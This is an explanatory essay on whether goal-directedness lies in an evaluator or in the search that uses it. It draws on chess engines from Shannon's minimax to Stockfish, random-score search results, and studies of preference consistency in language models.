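# Evaluators, search and agency: where the goal lies in game engines and best-of-n sampling

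## Rankings, choices and the argument to be tested

Many computer systems assign scores. A chess program scores positions, a route planner scores routes, and a reward model (a neural network trained to predict how people would rate an answer) scores a chatbot's output. Some systems also pursue outcomes, meaning that they act to bring about one outcome rather than another and act differently when circumstances change. AI safety researchers care how scoring and pursuit are related, because it is fairly easy to find out whether a system ranks outcomes consistently and much harder to find out whether it pursues any of them. According to one argument, a ranking alone never amounts to pursuit, and a goal appears only when something uses the ranking to decide what to do.

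A chess program, for example, normally contains an evaluation function, which takes a position and returns a number, by convention in units of a pawn. A score of +1.0 means that White's advantage is worth roughly one extra pawn. Someone could run this function over a database of games from before 1900 and use a short script to mark every move after which the mover's score fell by more than two pawns. This would produce a catalogue of nineteenth-century blunders without affecting any of the games. They could also connect the same function, unchanged, to a program that lists the legal moves in a live game, scores the position after each one and plays the move with the best score. The function does the same thing in both cases, but the second system heads for good positions, and if the opponent closes one route to them, it takes another.

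### Scores, orders and menus

The function in this example is a *ranker*, meaning anything that scores options or states, and so orders them, and outputs only those scores. If x has score s(x), then x ranks at least as high as y whenever s(x) ≥ s(y).

Decision theorists treat an ordering of outcomes as a set of rational preferences only if it is complete and transitive. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) state both conditions in *Utility Engineering*. *Completeness* means that for any two outcomes x and y, either x ranks above y, y ranks above x, or the two tie. *Transitivity* means that if x ranks above y and y ranks above z, then x ranks above z. Preferences that meet both conditions can be written as a utility function U, with U(x) > U(y) exactly when x ranks above y. The preferences determine only the order of the scores, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 50, 51 represent the same preferences as long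 as no gambles are involved.

A function that returns ordinary numbers meets both conditions automatically, because the ordering of numbers does. For example, a function that counted the pieces on dark squares would rank every chess position transitively but would be useless for playing chess.

Economists keep an order of this kind apart from a *choice function*. A choice function takes a menu S, the set of options actually available, and returns something from it. The familiar version picks the top of the menu:

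C(S) = {x in S : s(x) ≥ s(y) for every y in S}

The order is only a set of comparisons. It includes neither the menu S nor the instruction to take the top option. Suppose three legal moves lead to positions scored +0.8, +0.1 and −2.5 for the side to move. "Take the highest" selects the first. "Take the lowest" selects the third, which would suit a program designed to lose. "Take the one nearest zero" selects the second, which would suit a program designed to give a beginner an even game. The same order therefore yields three different choice functions. Without a menu, as in the database of old games, the order doesn't select anything.

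Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, gives two reasons why the act of choosing matters in its own right. First, preferences may depend on the process of choice, including who does the choosing. A guest may hope to end up with the largest slice of cake but not want to be the person who takes it. Second, people may have to choose before they have finished judging the options. A player with four seconds left on the clock has to move even if many candidate moves remain unexamined, so something other than a finished ranking must determine the move. Economists also use observed choices to infer an order that would account for them, which they call revealed preference, but this method starts with somebody who already chooses, so it doesn't justify inferring a chooser from an order.

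The *choice rule* is the step that turns scores into a selection. The *optimizer* is the larger part around it, which produces the options, looks ahead if it can, and selects by score. A *composite system* is a ranker and an optimizer joined so that the scores decide what happens. Here, a system is *goal-directed* if it selects what to do by its expected effect on some outcome, and changes the selection when the effects change. A machine that played the same list of twenty moves in every game might beat a careless opponent, but it would not be goal-directed, because it would keep playing the list after the moves had started to lose. Grace (2021) uses nearly the same idea in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*: "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". There are stricter and looser definitions of agency, and some systems count as agents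 under one but not another.

This report also uses four terms from game programming. A *ply* is one move by one player, so White's move and Black's reply are two plies. *Elo* is a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their score against each other. A player rated 200 points higher is expected to score about 76% of the available game points. A *value* is a prediction of the game's result from a given position. A *policy* gives each possible move a probability. A value is clearly a ranker's output. A policy is harder to classify because it ranks moves rather than positions, and adding the rule "play the most probable move" is enough to turn it into a player.

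### The four steps

With these terms the argument is short.

1. A ranker can be complete and transitive.
2. A ranker that only outputs scores brings nothing about, and the same scores can serve opposite ends.
3. Joined to an optimizer, the ranker yields behaviour that steers towards high-scored outcomes.
4. So goal-directedness belongs to the composite system, and consistency in the ranker is no evidence that the ranker is an agent.

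The second step needs some care because a running function does have effects, such as warming a processor and filling a file. But a state's high rank does not cause the function to bring that state about. The claim about opposite ends is easier to support, since the three rules above show that the same scores can serve a player who wants to win and one who wants to lose.

Step three is an empirical claim that holds only under some conditions. For example, an optimizer that generated only two of thirty legal moves would steer badly. Also, the composite steers towards a high score, which may not correspond to a won game. Where the scores are wrong, better selection can take the system further from what its builders intended.

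On step four, a whole can have a property that none of its parts has, but the ranker's contribution still matters, because changing the scores changes the outcome the system pursues. The ranker is roughly like the address on an envelope, which determines where the letter goes if there is a postal service to deliver it. The ranker does not itself pursue the outcomes it scores highly, and it would be odd to look inside it for a desire to reach them.

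The last clause, about evidence, can be made exact. On seeing that a system ranks things consistently, an observer should multiply the odds that it is an agent by

P(consistent | agent) / P(consistent | ranker only).

For a function that returns numbers, such as a chess evaluator, the denominator of this fraction is 1. The fraction therefore cannot exceed 1, so consistency cannot raise the odds and "no evidence" is strictly right. Other systems, such as language models, return no numbers, and an observer has to reconstruct their ranking from answers to many separate questions. Those answers might well have conflicted, so the denominator is less than 1 and "no evidence" may be too strong. How much consistency counts depends on how often a system with no aims would answer consistently anyway.

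### Where the argument comes from

Drexler (2019) makes a closely related argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices meet certain conditions of rationality must choose as if to maximize the expected value of some utility function. Drexler argues that this theorem does not imply that any sufficiently rational AI will be a maximizer with plans for the world, because the conditions exclude very little. A system violates them only if it makes choices that no possible utility function would fit. A system that never acts, values all outcomes equally, or acts only once does not violate them.

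Drexler then turns to predictive models, which work as fixed functions that map text to a translation, for example, or an action and a state to a predicted outcome. One of his examples takes an outcome and predicts whether people would approve of it. Applying such a function cannot violate the theorem's conditions, however much knowledge it contains, but a system that acts can use its output. Drexler imagines a car that drives to a destination the user chooses, with predictions of human approval informing the steering. In the vocabulary above, the approval predictor is the ranker, the steering software supplies the optimizer, and the car on the road is the composite. Drexler warns that services can be combined into full agents and that unintended agent-like behaviour is a real concern.

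Drexler's point is about the consistency of a system's outputs, regarded as acts, whereas step one is about the order that a ranker computes. A fixed function that compared outcomes in pairs could put A over B, B over C and C over A, which is not transitive, and still satisfy Drexler's condition, because some utility function rewards producing exactly those outputs. Both points support the conclusion that consistency is too easy to achieve to be a mark of pursuit.

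An earlier version draws the line elsewhere, between reporting the best action and carrying it out. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized a charity that worked on risks from advanced AI. He described two programs that both start with the instruction to calculate which action would maximize some parameter, given the existing data. The "tool" then summarizes the calculation for a user, while the "agent" carries out the action. His model of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best. He also counts as tools the chess engine Rybka and IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, which could list its top answers with their scores without speaking any of them.

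But the tool's first instruction already includes finding the best option. Karnofsky's tool therefore contains a ranker and most of an optimizer, and lacks only execution. A chess engine in analysis mode is similar, since it searches millions of positions and prints a move without playing it. Anyone who plays the printed moves, as people who cheat at online chess do, supplies the execution and completes the composite. The four steps don't settle whether the goal comes in with selecting or only with acting, and under the working meaning of "goal-directed", analysis mode is a borderline case. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes both of Karnofsky's instruction sets and contests the split because tools are under pressure to become agents. If that is right, step four still holds but is less reassuring, because few useful rankers would stay on their own for long.

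Drexler's *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) restates the case for current systems. He proposes separating the roles, so that some models draft plans, which are only documents, others evaluate them, people decide, and further models carry out tasks with limited authority and resources. He remarks that a system trained to win a game has not been trained to want to play. But he concedes that language models learn from text by people who had goals, and can reproduce goal-directed patterns when the context prompts them. Something like a goal could therefore enter a model without anybody deliberately attaching an optimizer.

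Grace objects to the argument on different grounds. Responding to Rohin Shah's claim that coherence does not entail goals, she argues that entailment is the wrong standard, because what matters is which behaviour becomes more likely. One of her examples is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for the morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and cannot attend the classes. Some peculiar set of preferences would explain these choices. But if the program values both the membership and the money, and weighs them differently each time, it has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and rivals without the fault have an advantage. Grace expects these pressures to make systems with preferences more goal-directed on average, though she does not say how strong they are.

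This largely does not apply to a chess evaluator, which has no preferences about its own scoring and cannot revise it. Grace allows that coherence arguments may not apply to a thing without anything like preferences. But the pressure on makers does affect the evaluator. Programmers tune its weights by putting it into a playing program and counting the results, and weights that work well with one kind of search often need retuning for another. The scores therefore partly reflect the optimizer they were tuned for. This makes ranker and optimizer less independent than the four steps imply, though it does not turn the evaluator into an agent.

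### Consistent answers from language models

The argument has become more pressing because language models, too, produce rankings. Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which of the two each model would prefer. The models had to reply "A" or "B". The researchers swapped the order of the options to average out any bias towards one letter, and fitted a utility model in which each outcome x has a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of preferring x to y is then

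P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution: the further apart the means and the smaller the variances, the more lopsided the choice. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Answering by coin-flip would give cycles a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns for three comparisons are circular, so the regularity is real. The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in these models and guide their actions.

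The first half of that conclusion fits step one. Under step four, the second half can't be inferred, at least without further evidence. The models did choose a letter in these tests, but their choice did not bring about the outcome described, the arrival of a parrot.

*Incoherent Values* (2026) also casts some doubt on whether models' preferences are consistent. It tested models on 100 "ladders", each a series of graded variations on one statement. If a model's preferences are coherent, each higher rung should win more often than the last against a common set of 30 other statements. A model may prefer A to B and an improved version of A to A, but still prefer B to the improved version. A utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes can miss such failures, which appear only in newly worded cases.

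Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' rankings of outcomes affect their behaviour. They obtained rankings from seven models over outcomes such as lives saved in different countries, and these rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them. They then set the models writing tasks, including essays and translations, framed as a competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won. One version of the prompt promised an outcome the model ranked high, and the other promised one it ranked low. Language models judged the two texts without seeing the promised outcome. The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Telling the models outright how much good performance mattered produced the better text 76.8% of the time, so the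 models had room to improve and the judges could detect it.

The models did respond to promises about sponsors. When the promised cause was harmful, their texts got worse, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with a version that named no cause. The researchers had picked causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid, so this could be a trained reluctance rather than the pursuit of a goal. A ranking might also affect behavior other than writing effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work that found models giving donation advice, and refusing requests, in line with their measured preferences. Still, the result is a clear example of a stable ranking with no visible connection to how hard a system works for what it ranks highest.

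### Two exchanges

Two tests help to locate the goal in a particular system. The first keeps the ranker and changes the optimizer. If the argument is right, the same scores should produce no steering when a program merely prints them, and steering in the opposite direction when the choice rule takes the lowest score instead of the highest. The second keeps the optimizer and replaces the ranker, or reverses it by negating every score. The system should then steer as competently as before, but towards different outcomes. If it kept heading for the old outcomes, that would count against the argument, since its direction must have come from somewhere other than the ranker. Poor performance after either change is harder to interpret, because parts tuned to each other may work badly with replacements even if the argument is right.

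Different systems test different parts of the argument. A hand-written chess evaluator contains its programmer's opinions about what wins games, so part of the goal may already lie in the scores. Random scores contain no such opinions, so if search over them still produces sensible moves, the optimizer must be supplying some of the direction. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, trained its evaluator on games played by its own search, which makes the evaluator and the search hard to separate. Some chess networks play well without search, which casts doubt on whether a goal requires a separate optimizer. Best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws n answers from a model and keeps the one that a ranker scores highest, may select too weakly to count as steering. When a single language model proposes the options, scores them and picks one, it is not obvious how to separate the evaluator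 from the optimizer, as either exchange requires.

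## A hand-written chess evaluator with minimax search

In the late 1940s, before any computer had played a full game of chess, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how one could. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes separate subprograms for scoring positions and choosing moves. Many engines still separate the two, so either part can be changed or removed without altering the other.

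### Shannon's formula

The scoring part is a *static evaluator*, a function that scores a position without looking at any further moves. Shannon's example, in slightly shorter notation, was

f = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

The sign Δ means White's number minus Black's, so a positive total favours White. K, Q, R, B, N and P are the numbers of kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I are the numbers of weak pawns that are doubled (two on one file), backward (behind the neighbouring pawns and unable to advance safely) and isolated (no friendly pawn on either neighbouring file). M is mobility, the number of legal moves. The king's weight of 200 accounts for checkmate, because losing the king outweighs everything else on the board. Shannon called 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates, and the dots stand for terms he left out, such as rooks on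 open files and attacks near the king.

The example position has few pieces, and it is White's turn. Letters a to h name the files, and numbers 1 to 8 name the ranks, starting from White's side. White has a king on g1, a queen on d1 and pawns on a2, e3, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on e7 and pawns on d5, e6, f7, g7 and h7.

Material is equal, so the first five terms come to zero. White's pawn on a2 is isolated and Black has no weak pawns, which subtracts 0.5. White has 27 legal moves and Black would have 24 if it were Black's turn, which adds 0.3. The total is −0.2, so Black is better by a fifth of a pawn. The function counts White's moves but doesn't evaluate the positions they lead to or select a move.

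### Minimax

Choosing a move takes several more subprograms. In Shannon's design, T0 makes a given move on the board, T1 to T6 find the moves of each kind of piece, and T7 uses them to list every legal move. T8 computes f. The master program, T9, makes each move in turn, gets a score for the resulting position and keeps the best move. In the terms used so far, T8 is the ranker and the other subprograms make up the optimizer.

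At a depth of one ply, T9 plays whichever move leads to the highest f. At two plies it also considers Black's answers. Black wants f to be low, so T9 assumes that Black will pick the answer with the lowest score, and it gives White's move that score:

value of a move = the minimum of f over all of Black's replies

The program then plays the move with the highest value. A deeper search works back from the final positions to the present one, taking the maximum value wherever White is to move and the minimum wherever Black is. This method is called *minimax*. Shannon illustrated it with three moves for White and three replies to each, which gives nine final positions. The lowest scores after White's three moves were +1, −7 and −6, so White should choose the first move, which guarantees at least +1 if the scores are accurate.

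Minimax already bears on the second step of the argument, that the same scores can serve opposite goals. The search uses one function, f, to choose moves for both players, and the only difference is that it picks the move with the highest score for White and the lowest for Black. An engine can therefore play either side with the same f.

Many programmers prefer a version that scores each position from the point of view of the side to move, so that one routine can maximize for both players. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Evaluation* does this by multiplying the total by +1 when White is to move and by −1 when Black is. Without this step, the evaluator's assessment of the position could still be sound, but the program would apply it for the wrong side half the time.

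### A queen and a defended pawn

In the position above, White's queen can take the pawn on d5. Black's pawn on e6 defends it and can take the queen in return. These are the scores before and after each capture:

| Position | Pieces and pawns only | Shannon's full formula |
|---|---|---|
| Before White moves | 0 | −0.2 |
| After the queen takes on d5 | +1 | +1.4 |
| After the pawn retakes | −8 | −9.6 |

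In the middle column, a one-ply program compares the 27 positions that White can reach. Material is level in 26 of them, and White is a pawn ahead in the other. The program chooses the position with the extra pawn and then loses its queen.

A two-ply program gives the capture a value of −8, because Black's best reply is to retake. The pawn advances to a3, e4 and h4 each have a value of −1, because they let Black take a pawn for nothing. The other 23 moves have a value of 0, and the program plays one of them. With the full formula, the mobility term would help decide which.

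The two programs use the same evaluator but apply it to different positions. The evaluator's ranking of positions is complete and transitive, but it puts the position just after the capture, which is a disaster for White, above all the alternatives.

Whether these programs are goal-directed depends on whether their choice of move changes when the effects of the moves change. Suppose the pawn on e6 stood on e5 instead. It would no longer defend d5, so the capture would win a pawn and the two-ply program would play it. The one-ply program would take the pawn in both cases. It does respond to some changes. If d5 were empty and another capture were available, it would not move its queen there. But it responds only to the piece count immediately after its own move. So the one-ply program also steers toward a goal, but it looks such a short way ahead that the steering is almost useless.

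How much lookahead a program needs depends on how good its evaluator is. Shannon's example is Nim, in which players take turns removing matches from piles. The players can write the pile sizes in binary, one under another, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Engineers built a machine that uses this rule and plays perfectly. An exact evaluator for chess would need only three values, for won, drawn and lost positions. A program that had one would need to look only one ply ahead, but it would still have to list the moves and apply a choice rule to take the best one.

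### Where the search stops

Chess has no known function of that kind, so programs search as deeply as they can. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, and Shannon estimated that three moves by each side would produce around a billion final positions. A program that evaluated each one in a microsecond would need more than 16 minutes to choose a single move.

*Alpha-beta pruning* avoids much of this work. In Shannon's nine-position example, suppose the program has found that White's first move guarantees +1. If the first reply it tries to the second move scores −7, the program drops that move without scoring Black's other two replies, because they could only make the move worse for White. If the first reply to the third move also rules that move out, the program scores five positions instead of nine. With 30 moves at every turn and a depth of four plies, the best possible move order reduces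 810,000 final positions to about 1,800. Alpha-beta always selects a move with the same value as the one full minimax would select, so it reduces the computation without changing what the search steers toward.

A search with a fixed depth can also stop in the middle of an exchange. If it stops after White takes Black's queen but before Black recaptures, it wrongly scores White as a queen ahead. Shannon therefore wanted programs to score only quiet positions, and to keep following captures and checks until they reached one, within a limit of about ten moves. Programmers now call this *quiescence search*. It would fix the one-ply program's mistake in the queen example. After the queen takes the pawn on d5, the program would follow the recapture, reach a score of −8 and leave the pawn alone.

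Quiescence search doesn't help when a loss can be delayed past the end of the search. Suppose a program searches six plies and finds that it will lose its queen on the sixth, but that giving up a rook first delays this until the eighth. Within six plies the rook sacrifice scores −5 and the line without it scores −9, so the program gives up the rook and then loses the queen too, for a total of −14. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, called this the *horizon effect* and attributed the errors to an interaction between the static evaluator and the rules for ending the search. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* reproduces an example from Berliner's doctoral thesis, in which Black's queenside pawns are about to win a white bishop on a4. Any human player can tell that the bishop is lost. A program that looks only three plies ahead can make threats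 elsewhere until the capture falls outside its search, and then score the bishop as if it were safe.

The program's goal depends on how the evaluator and the search interact. In the rook example, the evaluator counts the pieces correctly and the search lists the moves correctly, but the program makes a bad sacrifice because the search stops at six plies and applies the evaluator there. Its goal is a high score six plies from now. With the same evaluator and an eight-ply search, the program would have a slightly different goal and would keep its rook. The evaluator alone therefore doesn't fully specify even the target, so comparing it to an address on an envelope slightly overstates its role.

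### Reversing the scores and removing the search

Negating all the scores produces a program that tries to lose, as expected if the direction of play comes from the scores. But minimax also uses the scores to predict the opponent's moves, so the negated program treats Black as trying to lose too, and its predictions are wrong for an opponent who is trying to win and would take any material it left. In the queen position, a two-ply search with negated scores does not offer its queen on d5, because it predicts that Black would decline to retake and leave White with an extra pawn, which now counts against White. It rates all 26 other moves as equal, including the three that leave a pawn Black can safely take.

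The negated program does better by its own measure when it can force Black's reply. If the pawns and kings stay where they are, but White's queen is on d3 and Black's is on f8, White's queen can take the pawn on h7 with check. Black's only legal move is to take the queen with the king, because Black's own queen and pawns block three of the king's other squares and White's queen attacks the fourth, h8. The ordinary two-ply program values White's capture at −8 and avoids it, while the negated program values it at +8 and plays it. Chess composers have a similar genre of problem, the selfmate, in which White has to force an unwilling opponent to deliver checkmate.

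A programmer can also leave the scores alone and change the choice rule so that the program plays the move with the lowest value. The program still predicts Black's replies as usual, with Black trying to win. In the original position, it immediately takes on d5 and loses its queen.

These losing programs play worse than a program that moves at random. Shannon tried out T0 to T7 without an evaluator, so that the program picked a legal move at random, and he could usually checkmate it in four or five moves. He printed one game to illustrate "the utter purposelessness of random play", but pointed out in a note that some strategies are worse than random because they select moves that help the opponent. A program can play consistently worse than random only if something in it distinguishes good moves from bad ones. The negated program does this as well as the original, and uses the same search.

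Without T9, the evaluator can score any number of positions, such as −0.2 for the queen position and +1.4 for the position after the capture, but no game takes place. Without the scores from T8, T0 to T7 still play chess, but with no direction. Both halves of step two therefore hold in this test. The evaluator by itself brings about no result on the board, and a player who wants to lose can use its scores as well as one who wants to win.

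Shannon expected that changing the evaluator's coefficients would change a program's style, and changing the search depth would change its strength. A large penalty for weak pawns, for example, would produce a cautious positional player. But he recognized that extra terms in the formula could also add strength, and that following forcing moves further would produce a more tactical style. The division between direction and skill is therefore a good approximation for this kind of program, but not exact.

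### Stockfish

Stockfish is a free chess engine that volunteers have developed since 2008. It still relies largely on alpha-beta search, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026). It no longer has a hand-written evaluator. In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network as an alternative evaluator. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, both evaluators assigned a value to a position, which the search used to find the best move. The old one calculated the value from chess concepts that experts had chosen, while the new one uses basic facts about the board.

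NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network" (the letters are in reverse order). One move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program recalculates the part that depends on them and reuses the rest. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. Pohl (2026), who runs engine matches on two laptops, reports about 500,000 positions per second for Stockfish 19 on a single processor thread.

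Changing the evaluator was close to swapping one ranker for another under the same optimizer. Stockfish 12, the first full release with the network, reportedly won ten times as many game pairs as it lost against Stockfish 11, although new releases usually improve the search as well. The engine still played to win and did so much better, as expected when the new scores track the same outcome more accurately. The developers deleted the old evaluator in 2023. The Stockfish team released version 19 in September 2026 and measured a gain of up to 44 Elo over version 18.

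Stockfish's best-known rival is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Leela uses a much larger network than Stockfish and a different kind of search. Dionisopoulos and colleagues take the two engines' ratings from the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), which volunteer testers maintain. On 19 April 2026, with 15 minutes for every 40 moves, Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444, a gap of 208 points.

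Other lists show a much smaller gap. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) includes a table for Fischer random chess, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. Stockfish 18 is rated 4093 and Leela 4080, with a margin of error of 21 points on Leela's figure, and an engine called Reckless is ahead of both with 4101. Pohl fixes Stockfish 19 at 3905 on his own list and warns that no engine rating corresponds to a human one. Only rating differences within a single list are meaningful. All these figures rate complete players, each consisting of an evaluator, a search and a computer, because an evaluator that plays no games can't have an Elo rating.

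### Whether the scores already contain the aim

One fair objection is that these evaluators are clearly not neutral lists of facts. Shannon gave the king a value of 200 because the aim of chess is checkmate. He wrote the evaluator to suit the optimizer, leaving out pieces that attack two targets at once and some other tactical devices because he expected the search to deal with them. He also suggested that a higher-level program could adjust the coefficients based on game results.

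Stockfish's developers went much further in this direction. They tuned the old evaluator on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that plays tens of thousands of games to decide whether to accept a change. Fishtest had played more than 10 billion games by November 2026. The developers trained the first neural network on evaluations of millions of positions after a search of moderate depth. For version 19 they used hundreds of billions of training positions, rescored by a strong Leela network. The evaluator's scores therefore result from a great many attempts to win at chess. On this view, the aim of winning was already in the scores before anyone attached a search to them.

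The usual reply is that a history like this shows what the evaluator is for, and that having a purpose is different from pursuing it. People compile tide tables to get ships safely into harbour, but someone could use the same table to run a ship aground. Similarly, the negated chess program uses the results of that tuning to lose.

The reply is right about pursuit, but the objection shows that step two claims a little too much if it suggests that scores don't depend on anyone's goals. Players who want to win, to lose or to keep the game even can all use Shannon's f, because they all care about who is ahead, which is what f estimates. But f would be of little use to someone who wanted to end with a symmetrical pawn pattern. The designer's aim determines what the scores measure, and the search determines whether the program seeks more of it, less of it or a particular amount. If a network is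 trained on searched positions to predict the result of a search, its scores already reflect some looking ahead, but it still returns only a number and something else chooses the move.

A rule change would also separate the designer's aim from the program's. Suppose the organizers of a tournament announced that the player who got checkmated would win. Shannon's evaluator would still return −0.2 for the queen position, and the complete program would still try to win material and give checkmate, because it selects moves by f and the announcement doesn't change f. Shannon would notice the new rule and put a minus sign in front of the formula.

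## Chess search over random scores

Shannon's evaluator contains a good deal of chess knowledge, so a program built around it may play well mostly because of its scores. To see what search does without that knowledge, Beal and Smith (1994), in *Random Evaluations in Chess*, replaced the evaluator with a random number generator. Their program searched every line to a fixed depth, gave each final position a random score and chose a move by minimax. At a depth of one ply the chosen move is random, but at greater depths the program plays much better than chance.

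### The matches

As an opponent for the program with random scores, Beal and Smith wrote a control program called lookahead-zero. It searches just as deeply and scores finished positions, such as checkmates, correctly, but it scores every unfinished position as zero. Usually all its moves tie and it picks one at random. When a checkmate lies within the search, it can play or avoid it as well as the program with random scores can. An opponent that only picked legal moves at random would be a poorer control, because a three-ply search finds any checkmate that it can force in two moves and would win some games for that reason alone, whatever scores it gave to other positions.

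Smith (2000) reprints the paper with its full tables in *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains*. Games could end in a draw by stalemate or when too few pieces remained for checkmate. The researchers ignored the rules that let a player claim a draw after a threefold repetition or 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. Instead, they stopped unfinished games at 200 moves and awarded them to the side with more material, or scored them as draws if material was equal. This could have favored one of the programs, but fewer than 5% of the games at two or more plies lasted that long, and in most of those one side was at least five pawns ahead.

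In two further sets of matches, both programs also counted material. One program multiplied the material balance by a large number and added a small random one, so that the random part could only separate positions with equal material. Its opponent used the material balance alone and broke ties at random when it chose its move. In one version the programs counted material as soon as the search stopped, and in the other they first followed captures to the end. These are the shares of the points that went to the program with random numbers, counting a draw as half a point:

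| Depth in plies | Random scores only | Material plus random | Material after captures plus random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.2% | 50.3% | 49.6% |
| 2 | 55.1% | 56.1% | 60.4% |
| 3 | 61.3% | 55.7% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 96.1% | 82.2% | 81.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 63.7% | 97.0% |

Each figure for one to four plies comes from 1,000 games. With random scores only, the two-ply program won 389 games, lost 288 and drew 323. If the two programs had been equally strong, a gap that wide would occur about once in 10,000 such matches. The five-ply program won all 200 of its games.

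With a plain material count, the effect does not grow steadily with depth. It drops from 82.2% at four plies to 63.7% at five, over 600 games. Smith attributes the drop to fixed-depth material counts swinging between odd and even depths, which is why chess programs use quiescence search.

All these results come from games against a very weak opponent. In a 2010 forum thread, *Questions for the Stockfish team*, the programmer Daniel Shawul reported that his engine with random scores won only 6 of 300 games against a simple hobby engine. He attributed those wins to spotting short checkmates. That reasonably explains his result, but it can't explain Beal and Smith's, because their control program could spot the same checkmates.

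### A tree with two moves

A small game shows how random scores can produce better-than-random play. Suppose White has two moves. Move A leaves Black two replies, and move B leaves Black four. A two-ply search gives each of the six resulting positions an independent random score between 0 and 1. Black would choose the lowest score available, so A's value is the lower of two scores and B's is the lowest of four. White plays the move with the higher value.

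Each of the six numbers is equally likely to be the lowest, and four of them are under B. When the lowest is under B, B is worth less than A and the program plays A, so it plays A with probability 2/3. A one-ply search scores only the two positions immediately after A and B, so it picks each move half the time.

In general, if A leaves a replies and B leaves b, then

P(the program plays A) = b / (a + b).

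White's own options have the opposite effect. Suppose moves C and D each leave Black a single reply, after which White has four continuations if it played C and two if it played D. White will take the highest score, so a three-ply search plays C if the highest of the six numbers falls under C, which has probability 2/3. The numbers carry no information about any position, but the highest of many random numbers tends to be higher than the highest of a few, and the lowest of many tends to be lower.

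So the search tends to choose moves that leave White many options and Black few. The mobility term in Shannon's formula rewards the same thing directly. Smith notes that random scores are in one sense an inefficient way to measure mobility. But they reflect choices at every depth of the search, whereas an evaluator that counted legal moves would measure mobility only at the final positions. Replying to a reader in *An Answer*, Beal (1994) suggested that random scores might therefore do better than a direct count in very deep searches, though he had not tested this.

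### The domination theorem

Levene and Fenner (2001), in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees with Random Leaf Values*, proved a general version of the result. They assumed that, after any given move by White, all positions at the same depth have the same number of legal moves. One move *dominates* another if, at every depth of the search, it leaves Black no more choices and White no fewer. By their *domination theorem*, a search over random scores is at least as likely to pick the dominating move as the other, and strictly more likely if the two moves leave different numbers of choices at any depth.

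In one example, a move leaves Black two replies and gives White three continuations after each. A rival move leaves Black three replies and gives White two continuations after each. The first move dominates the second, and a three-ply search picks it about 75% of the time when the scores are fine enough to rule out ties.

The theorem concerns only how often the program picks a move. Whether the move is good depends on the game, so Levene and Fenner add a *mobility assumption*: a move by White is better the more it restricts Black's choices and the less it restricts White's later ones. The mathematics does not establish this assumption, but it is plausible for chess. They cite a study of grandmaster games by Dap Hartmann that found a strong correlation between mobility and winning.

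Many pairs of moves also fall outside the theorem. If the rival move in the example left Black one reply and White two continuations, it would restrict both players more, and neither move would dominate. The search would then slightly favour the rival if the random scores could take three or more values, but not if they could take only two. Domination also does not guarantee that searching deeper helps. To show that it does, Levene and Fenner had to assume that good moves lead to a much larger advantage in mobility further down the tree, and that the deeper search looks at least two plies further.

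### When searching deeper makes play worse

Nau (1980) showed in *Pathology on Game Trees* that there are infinitely many game trees in which searching deeper makes decisions more and more random. Researchers call this *lookahead pathology*. It occurs in *uniform* trees, in which every position has the same number of moves, if the evaluator's errors are independent of one another and frequent enough. Chess programmers had good reason to expect the opposite, because deeper search nearly always led to better moves in their programs.

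Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, gives a simple model of how errors can multiply. Every position in it is either won or lost for the player to move, every position has b moves, and the evaluator misjudges a small proportion of positions at random. A position is lost only if all b moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. If the evaluator misjudges any one of these, the search will report a win that isn't there. A won position with only one winning move is also vulnerable, since an error about that move hides the win. Each extra ply multiplies the overall error rate by

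bk / (1 − k),

where k is the proportion of lost positions, which solves (1 − k)ᵇ = k. With 20 moves per position, the factor is 2.37. An evaluator that is wrong about one position in 1,000 would then give the wrong result about 3% of the time after a four-ply search.

In real chess, unlike in this model, neighbouring positions tend to have the same value. A player who is a queen ahead usually has many winning moves, so one misjudged move rarely matters. Beal added this clustering to the model by letting some positions lead only to wins or only to losses. With 16 moves per position, looking ahead began to reduce errors once about 30% of the groups of positions reachable in one move were clustered in this way. In the endgame of king and pawn against king, where he could check every position, 70% to 80% of the groups were.

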